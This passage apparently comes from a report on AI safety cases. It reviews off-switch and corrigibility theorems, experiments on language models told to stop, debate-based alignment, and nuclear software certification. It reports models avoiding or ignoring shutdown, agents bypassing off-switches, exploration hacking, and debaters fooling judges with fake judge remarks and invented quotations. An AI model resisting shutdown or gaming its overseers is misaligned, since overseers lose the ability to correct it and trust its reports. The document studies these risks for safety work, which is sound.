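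Designers could try to get more deference by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A wrong prior

The proof assumes that the robot's prior, meaning its starting beliefs, is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it is not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework for robots that learn a human's preferences while serving them.) The example has two equally common types of human. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error leads the robot to value the risky action at +54 for the second type.

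The faulty robot prefers the risky action for both types, so nothing it learns about the human can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the human is of the second type. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's average payoff, and since the human can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

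Carey then tries several repairs.

- The designers hard-wire the robot to obey the button. The human orders the safe action, then shutdown if the robot does the risky one anyway, and the average rises to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the button, the faulty version takes it.
- The designers pay the robot a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, and is useless.
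- The designers pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by carrying on, a method called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs it slightly and avoids the button if doing so earns it slightly.

The off-switch theorem is therefore least dependable when something else in the system has gone wrong, which is when an off switch is needed. Carey argues that shutdown should rely on one small, verified module rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. Such a module would also be much easier to audit, although the first repair shows that someone must still check for ways around it.

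### Hidden information, repeated tasks and other agents

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The assistant can see whether the code is in the legacy or modern format, but only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely.

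| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant has the same goal, they do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch.

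Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the human is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant already knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Developers therefore can't assume that giving reviewers a better dashboard strengthens the assistant's incentive to defer. Slightly widening the channel for messages may also weaken that incentive, although full reports from the assistant would restore it.

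The original game also has no penalty for asking the human. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the result depends on this. With the invented numbers, waiting gains 1.5, so a robot would stop asking if each question took more than 1.5 worth of the human's time and attention.

The game also ends after one decision. A robot with a hundred tasks ahead of it would learn from a shutdown order only that its current proposal was bad, and could expect to do more good by staying on and proposing something else. Designers can repair the argument by letting the human reject a proposal without shutting the robot down. The robot could then infer from a shutdown order that no other proposal is worth hearing.

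Agrawal and colleagues ask whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own choice, and if no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait. Two corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the benefits of their actions add up, but they may not if the benefits combine in other ways.

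For example, suppose two robots each have the invented action, and the human errs 10% of the time. Alone, each robot has an expected payoff of 7.95 from waiting and 7.5 from acting, so it waits. Now suppose that two good actions together bring a bonus of 10. If one robot is already acting, the other adds 15.6 on average by acting at once and 15.24 by waiting. The bonus increases the loss from the human's mistaken refusals, so both robots acting at once is an equilibrium, which tests of each robot alone would not reveal.

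### Definitions of human control

Deferring in a one-move game is a weak form of control. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term corrigibility in 2015, also required that an agent tolerate or help with shutdown, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and keep any new agents it creates under the same control. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formalize part of this with causal influence diagrams.

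In their model, the agent first makes a decision that may affect what the human asks for. The human then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not, the agent decides whether to comply, and shutdown either happens (S = 0) or does not. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might influence a user who is about to leave, or it might open a new window after the user has closed the conversation. They define three properties.

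- An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that someone imposes the request from outside, so the agent must also obey requests that it would normally have headed off. Shutdown includes any other agents it has created.
- The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, shutting down is better than carrying on.
- An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human no worse off on average, so E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

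Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that, on average, such an agent benefits the human or at least does no harm. If continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The average result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an average value of at least zero because the agent is cautious.

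Carey and Everitt also call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would leave the human better off, whether or not anyone asks. The chatbot could meet this condition by confusing the user, working out what the user really wants, and then doing the opposite of the muddled instruction. This would serve the user's present wishes, but a user who came to care about being obeyed would have lost control. They prove that the human remains in control after such a change of mind if and only if the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant, provided the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

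These definitions suit a safety case because they concern behaviour, which reviewers can observe. They are hard to meet, since obedience and vigilance must hold with probability one. They also do not exclude all manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and talk the user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would still have no reason to stop it.

Carey and Everitt also examine methods for building such agents. One, causal indifference, is a path-specific objective like those for the recommender. The agent prepares for a shutdown request but gains nothing by influencing whether one comes. It has no incentive to keep the human well informed, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that the human will be vigilant. Their own algorithm imposes all three properties as constraints, but checking them requires the human's true utility function. As they point out,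 a developer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions.

### Theorems that predict resistance

Some theorems instead give conditions under which an agent will resist shutdown. In a safety case, these theorems are defeaters, because the developer has to show why the conditions don't apply.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved one such theorem in 2024, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley makes six assumptions.

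1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It doesn't mind when probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
6. It cares about what follows from its treatment of the button and not about the treatment itself.

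Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 5, and interfering has an expected value of 9. The sixth assumption ensures that the act of interfering does not itself reduce this 4-point advantage.

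Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather keep what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs, by warning it that carrying on is dangerous, or appeal to a preference for doing as people ask. In the off-switch game, the human's objection changes the robot's beliefs. After a rational human objects, the robot expects staying on to be worse than shutdown, so the theorem predicts that it will favour shutdown.

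The objection is a good one against the claim Thorstad is targeting, that resistance is inevitable. It is less helpful to a developer, who has to show in a safety case that the trained agent actually responds to requests in this way.

One proposal for avoiding the theorem's conclusion is to train agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they never prefer a longer one to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long the game lasts. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Thorstad objects that these agents sacrifice a lot of performance. They still choose at random between a short game and a long one when the long one offers far more coins.

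Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a theorem about agents in situations that training never covered. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a second reward function. Under this second function, shutdown is no longer best for a sufficiently patient agent. Both functions fit the training data equally well, because training never reached either state. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the data, and there are many states the agent can keep returning to, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

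Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption because modern systems carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right about the assumption as stated, but experiments are needed to determine how well obedience in particular carries over.

### Making deference outweigh everything else

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. The weights are effectively lexicographic, so no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher up the list.

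If the task is worth between −15 and +15, weights of 63, 33, 32, 31 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first utility and acting at once scores −1, a difference of 2 × 63 = 126 points. Acting can gain at most 64 + 31 + 30 = 125 points from truthfulness, side effects and the task. Waiting is therefore always the best policy in the one-round game, even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. Nayebi's agent waits even with the invented action and a human who errs 30% of the time, when waiting is worth only 5.85 and acting is worth 7.5.

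The theorem does not assume a rational human or a sound prior, but it does assume that the system has these five utilities with these weights. Nayebi allows for imperfect learning by bounding the probability of a failure at C × ε, where ε is the shortfall in the agent's planning plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. With the weights above, C is 2⅓. For this bound to be below 1%, even a perfect planner would need a learned utility that is never wrong by more than about 0.001 points, on a scale where a lie loses the agent 64 points. Larger weights would widen the safety margins, but would also multiply any error in the utilities they apply to.

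The limit on error applies to every possible situation, but tests can only sample situations. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and shows that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules. Such checks are feasible over a fixed number of steps.

### What language models do when told to stop

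None of these theorems refers to a language model, so the learning claim needs its own evidence. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and observed how seven models responded. They used two sets of programming tasks and a set of real conversations between developers and AI tools. The models could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, non-compliance rates were 0.8% and 3.6% on the two sets of tasks and 1.4% in the conversations.

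The averages combine very different results. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of tests on one set of tasks and 0.9% on the other, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on both. On the programming tasks, most non-compliant agents issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for not complying.

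Doubt about who sent a request should act like human error in the off-switch game, because it weakens the link between the request and what the operator wants. Earlier runs without signatures mostly fit this. On one set of tasks, non-compliance was 23.0% without signatures and 0% with them for Fable 5, and 47.5% and 11.7% for Qwen, although it was slightly lower without signatures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is rough, because the runs without signatures tried each request at only one point per task instead of ten. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Anyone making a deployment claim about shutdown therefore has to explain how the system distinguishes real requests from false ones.

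The wording of instructions also affects whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and it means that test results apply only to the wording tested.

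Four models complied in all 3,000 of their tests on developer conversations, but this doesn't show that their failure rate is zero, as Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires. If the tests were independent, the results would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the tests came from only 50 conversations, and if failures cluster by conversation, up to 6% of similar conversations could still produce failures.

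Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. Their experiment provides evidence about whether models obey shutdown requests, but little about the incentive to prevent those requests, which is the subject of Thornley's theorem. The models were also pursuing goals given in their instructions, so the results may not carry over to a model that acquired its own goals in training.

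### The residual assumptions

A safety case that cites any of these results also relies on that result's assumptions, so each assumption needs an entry in the assumption register. "Partly" in the table means that tests can find violations but cannot rule them out.

| Result | Residual assumption | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The human's error rate stays below the agent's threshold | Yes for common cases, with staged decisions that have known answers; partly for rare, dangerous ones |
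| | The agent's prior and reward function contain no serious error | Partly, by planting known errors |
| | Once the agent waits, the switch works | Yes, by inspection and regular drills |
| | Asking costs little, and later tasks give no reason to stay on | Partly, by measuring the cost of delays and testing agents with work still to do |
| Hidden information (Garber and colleagues) | The human knows everything relevant that the agent has observed | Partly, by comparing the agent's records with what reviewers saw |
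| Several agents (Agrawal and colleagues) | The benefits of the agents' actions add up | Partly, by testing the agents together as well as alone |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | The agent always obeys, and so does every agent it creates | Partly; no number of tests establishes "always" |
| | The human always notices when shutdown is needed | Partly, with staged incidents |
| | Shutting down does no harm on average | Yes where rehearsal is safe; otherwise partly, in simulation |
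| Thornley's theorem, as a defeater | The agent cares about obeying requests, or has no preference about how long it runs | Partly, with tests in which it could block a request |
| Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, as a defeater | Obedience carries over to situations outside training | Partly, by keeping some shutdown situations out of training |
| Weighted utilities (Nayebi) | The learned utilities are accurate in every situation | Partly, by sampling situations |
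| | The agent's planning is close to optimal | Partly, on problems small enough to solve exactly |

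## The debate sketch, which argues that honesty is the winning strategy

The off-switch theorems rely on a human who can tell a good action from a bad one. This judgment becomes harder when an AI system does two weeks of research overnight and nobody has time to check it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that training to win would teach honesty.

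In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case around this incentive. A safety case sketch outlines an argument that a developer could make one day, with guesses where the evidence does not yet exist. Buhl and colleagues describe theirs as the first whose central evidence is theory about a training method instead of test results.

### Debate as a game

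Suppose one AI system, Alice, has written a large change to a company's software, and another, Bob, looks for flaws in it. Bob says that a certain function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through the function step by step, and Bob challenges one step, a call to an outside library. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version. A human can check the version number in a minute without reading the rest of the code. The example comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

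The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Alice has a good reply to every challenge if her answer is right, but if it is wrong, Bob has a challenge that she cannot meet. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

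Real debaters cannot play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose they debate whether a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test tells both debaters that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. He has to guess, and then Alice splits the range he chose into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,000.

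This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debates between people. Lying about the number is a winning strategy under these rules.

### Betting on the other side's estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Their prover-estimator debate works as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
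2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she bet on, she wins the difference from him. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses the difference.
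5. In the last round a human judges the remaining subclaim directly, and this verdict settles the final bet.

The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in a lie wins back more than she has lost.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice bets that one of these figures is too low, and a human can check that range. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the factor is.

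This can also make honest arguments lose. If a conclusion needs every one of fifty subclaims to be true, Bob can cast serious doubt on it by being slightly too doubtful about each. The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, as measured by a number ρ: if no subclaim is more than 1% likely to be wrong, the conclusion may be at most ρ% likely to be wrong. When two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, the claim that a majority find this has a ρ of about 4. When only 50 of 99 studies find it, ρ is 50, because any one bad study among the 50 overturns the majority. Alice loses debates over unstable arguments even when she is right, which makes the system less useful but does not help her lie.

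The main result is that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response. This requires that her argument be stable and that she know the answers to its subclaims, with each condition holding on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. Training must also come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the equilibrium payoffs.

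These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256. To guarantee fewer than one wrong answer in a thousand, ε must be 0.0002, so each condition must fail on less than one question in a million. A real system might do better than the theorem guarantees, but a developer who cites it for that error rate has to defend these figures.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used a mistaken definition of stability. Three of the paper's present authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had relied on the protocol in May 2025, before its proof appeared.

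Even the corrected proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by adjusting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. These adjustments require the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

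*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these limits in October. In its protocol, Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so one random pick from the papers she counts exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes three levels deep, the chance is at least 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions catch her about 99% of the time. With 99 papers at each level, checking every branch would take almost a million checks.

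Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. The protocol still handles only stable problems. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

### The sketch's four claims

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so even an innocent mistake counts as dishonest.

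Their argument has four key claims, which do not map one to one onto the formal, modelling, learning and deployment claims.

| Key claim in the sketch | Place in the four-claim division | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to best play | Learning claim | Proof that suitable players exist; nobody knows how to show that the model explored enough |
| 2. With such play, the agent is rarely wrong | Formal claim for the theorem; modelling claim for the judges and the questions | Corrected theorem; small experiments on judging; nothing on whether real research questions are stable |
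| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Deployment claim | A plan to keep training the agent on debates about its work |
| 4. The setting can tolerate that error rate | Side claim about the hazard; the isolation measures belong to the deployment claim | An outline for research sabotage; none yet for malicious code or escape from the data centre |

The largest gap is in the support for the first claim. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. A model can protect a habit by deliberately avoiding the alternatives, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, Bob might never raise a certain kind of objection, and his reward would level off just as if he had nothing left to learn.

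This also weakens a check that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, in which developers use Alice's average payoff to judge whether training succeeded. The check relies on a lying Alice earning less than an honest one, but she can earn just as much if Bob holds back. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice, training Bob further against her, and seeing whether her reward falls. If one model plays both parts, however, it could hold back in this test too. They expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside the model.

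They would still rather work on this problem than try to detect scheming directly, because reward that a model has passed up is easier to define than a hidden intention. They admit that their belief that exploration hacking is the main threat to convergence is mostly a hunch, and they leave the evidence box for it blank. They also have no good evidence that training won't get stuck short of best play.

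Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory analysed the debate game but largely ignored training. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and see one verdict per question. They construct cases in which debaters cannot learn the right answers by competing, but would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated. The equilibrium theorem does not rule out such cases, though language models may never encounter them.

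The second claim has to be argued indirectly because nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare the short debate with an imaginary full one, in which the debaters make every possible argument and people judge every branch. The theorem is meant to show that the short debate gives nearly the same answers as the full one. That the full debate would reach the truth is a modelling claim, and there are several reasons to doubt it. A researcher's sense that an experiment looks promising may be impossible to lay out as a chain of arguments. A debater could also use one word in different senses in different subclaims. Judges who see only the end of a branch would miss this, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent it.

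The judges may share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes in judging to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. In ordinary online learning, a learner's error rate can fall towards the rate of wrong labels, but Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debate problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. Their proof lets an adversary choose the wrong verdicts, so it does not contradict Buhl and colleagues' point about random mistakes. But the mistakes would be far from random if a debater sought out the judge's weak spots, which is a reason for more caution.

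For the third claim, the plan is to hold debates about every answer and action during use, and to retrain the agent at short intervals. This should correct drift in the agent's behaviour, but it cannot correct errors the judge has always missed, because the same judge supplies the new rewards.

### Why no single error may be catastrophic

The theorem limits how often the agent is wrong, but not when or how badly. An agent that gets one answer in a thousand wrong will make a thousand errors in a million answers. Since Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors will get past the judge, they assume that a hostile and highly competent system chose each one. If a single error could cause a catastrophe, such a system would have a thousand opportunities to cause one. They therefore limit the sketch to what Paul Christiano calls low-stakes settings, in which the agent can do little damage before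 the next round of retraining.

The argument then needs a value for Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. Suppose a run involves 2,000 actions and Z is 10. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run contains two bad actions on average. If errors occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could take no bad actions in four runs out of five and ten in the fifth, with the same average error rate. A safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that errors do not cluster.

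Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop the agent from spreading one plan over many runs. Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same system might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a false paper, all three of three debates would miss it one time in a thousand. But a paper that exploited a blind spot in the judge could pass all three.

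In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail. Retraining after an error doesn't help if the error has already caused a catastrophe, and the developer would need separate evidence that the agent was not merely behaving well during training. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about candidate actions before the agent takes them, but say this would only partly solve the problem.

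### What debate training has produced so far

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the main comparison, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the debaters' results.

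When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

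Bob learned to quibble rather than be honest, even when one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because his reward depended on Alice losing. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. This simpler game did not meet the sketch's requirement that honesty be the best strategy for both debaters.

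Instructing Alice to give wrong answers also had little lasting effect. She gave them at first, but training brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. This supports the idea that training follows incentives, though an instruction is much easier to override than an aim a model has acquired in training and is hiding.

An error rate of about 25% is far above one in a thousand. Mathematics may also be an unfavourable test for the theory, because one bad step can make a proof fail, so proofs are rarely stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for fuzzier evidence. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on questions involving such evidence, where they expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to spot.

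Experiments give conflicting results on how much Bob's own training contributes. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which researchers sample many answers and keep those the judge scores highest. On programming problems, this selection without a critic raised Alice's win rate and lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but also selecting the critic's best replies made no clear difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The most likely explanation is that full training pushes Alice much harder to find the judge's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may start to matter only under more optimization pressure.

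Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judging alone, without any training, which they describe as a test of one prerequisite of the debate safety case. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Before accepting any debate-based case, a reviewer could ask whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

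People may be better judges than small models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved people's judgements, while its effect on the models ranged from significant gains to losses. In the sketch, a model stands in for the human judge during training, so evidence that people judge debates well does not show that the model does.

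### A programme of sketches and its critics

The debate sketch is part of a wider programme at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep the commitments in their safety frameworks. The format can stay the same as models improve, while the argument inside it changes. For weaker models, developers can argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. For stronger ones, they can argue that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to do harm. Eventually they will have to argue that the model would not try, which is what the debate sketch attempts to show.

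In the institute's plan, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for faults in it. The red team either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also want companies to use the safety case after release. For example, if someone posts a new way around a model's safeguards, the response team could check whether the case already covers it. The open problems they list include which notation suits frontier AI, how far test results generalise, and whether capability tests bring out everything a model can do.

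In 2024, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* warned that early sketches would not inspire much confidence. It argued for filling in details anyway, even by guesswork, because holes are easier to find in a detailed argument. The debate sketch supports this reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer their theorem as a contribution to one part of the sketch and say that many holes remain, and Elasky and colleagues set out to test a specific assumption from it.

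Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic complaint from safety engineering, arguing that alignment safety cases borrow the name of an established method but use it differently. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to write a justification once the system exists. This is only partly true of the debate sketch, which plans the training, the setting and the continued checks together. But Buhl and colleagues started from a training method and looked for a setting where it might be enough, and they work through only one of the three threats they identify.

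Another worry is that writing safety cases would distort researchers' judgement. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* thinks it would make them look for reasons why a model is safe. In the same piece, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to have only a small influence on companies, especially the less responsible ones. The debate sketch openly shows its blank evidence boxes, but it comes from a government institute with no model to sell. A company that needs a finished case before a launch would be under much more pressure to fill those boxes with weak evidence.

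## How nuclear regulators accept proof as evidence for reactor protection software

Since the late 1980s, when plant operators began to rely on software for emergency shutdown, nuclear regulators have had to decide how much weight to give mathematical proof. They accepted proof as evidence but also required tests. British regulators limited the reliability that operators could claim for software, and the country's first reactor with a computerised protection system also had a backup system that used no software.

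These proofs covered the actual program that would run in the plant, whereas the recommender, off-switch and debate theorems describe ideal agents. Reviewers of an AI safety case therefore have reason to give such theorems less weight than the nuclear regulators gave these proofs.

### Darlington's function tables

Darlington is a four-reactor plant east of Toronto, built by the utility Ontario Hydro. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects liquid poison into the moderator, the fluid that slows the neutrons. In 1982 Ontario Hydro decided, with the regulator's agreement, to put the decision logic of both systems entirely into software, a first for Canada. The code came to 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal (Kelly, *Parnas Tables*), and by 1987 the regulator had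 concerns about it.

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) reports that the developers had tested the software thoroughly, but their requirements documents were not detailed enough. The regulator asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice, and the companies followed his scheme in 1989 and 1990.

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, using existing documents and their experts' knowledge.
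2. A team of analysts went through the code and wrote a function table for each subprogram, giving its outputs purely in terms of its inputs.
3. A separate team compared these tables with the description and examined every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the system's behaviour.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator at a meeting that an independent consultant moderated.

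Such a comparison can find errors like this invented one. A program must order a shutdown when the pressure reaches 10.0 units and cancel the order only when the pressure has fallen to 9.8, so that the signal does not flicker. The programmer has written "greater than 10.0" instead of "at least 10.0".

| Pressure | Required output | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or below | No shutdown | No shutdown |
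| Between 9.8 and 10.0 | Same as before | Same as before |
| Exactly 10.0 | Shutdown | Same as before |
| Above 10.0 | Shutdown | Shutdown |

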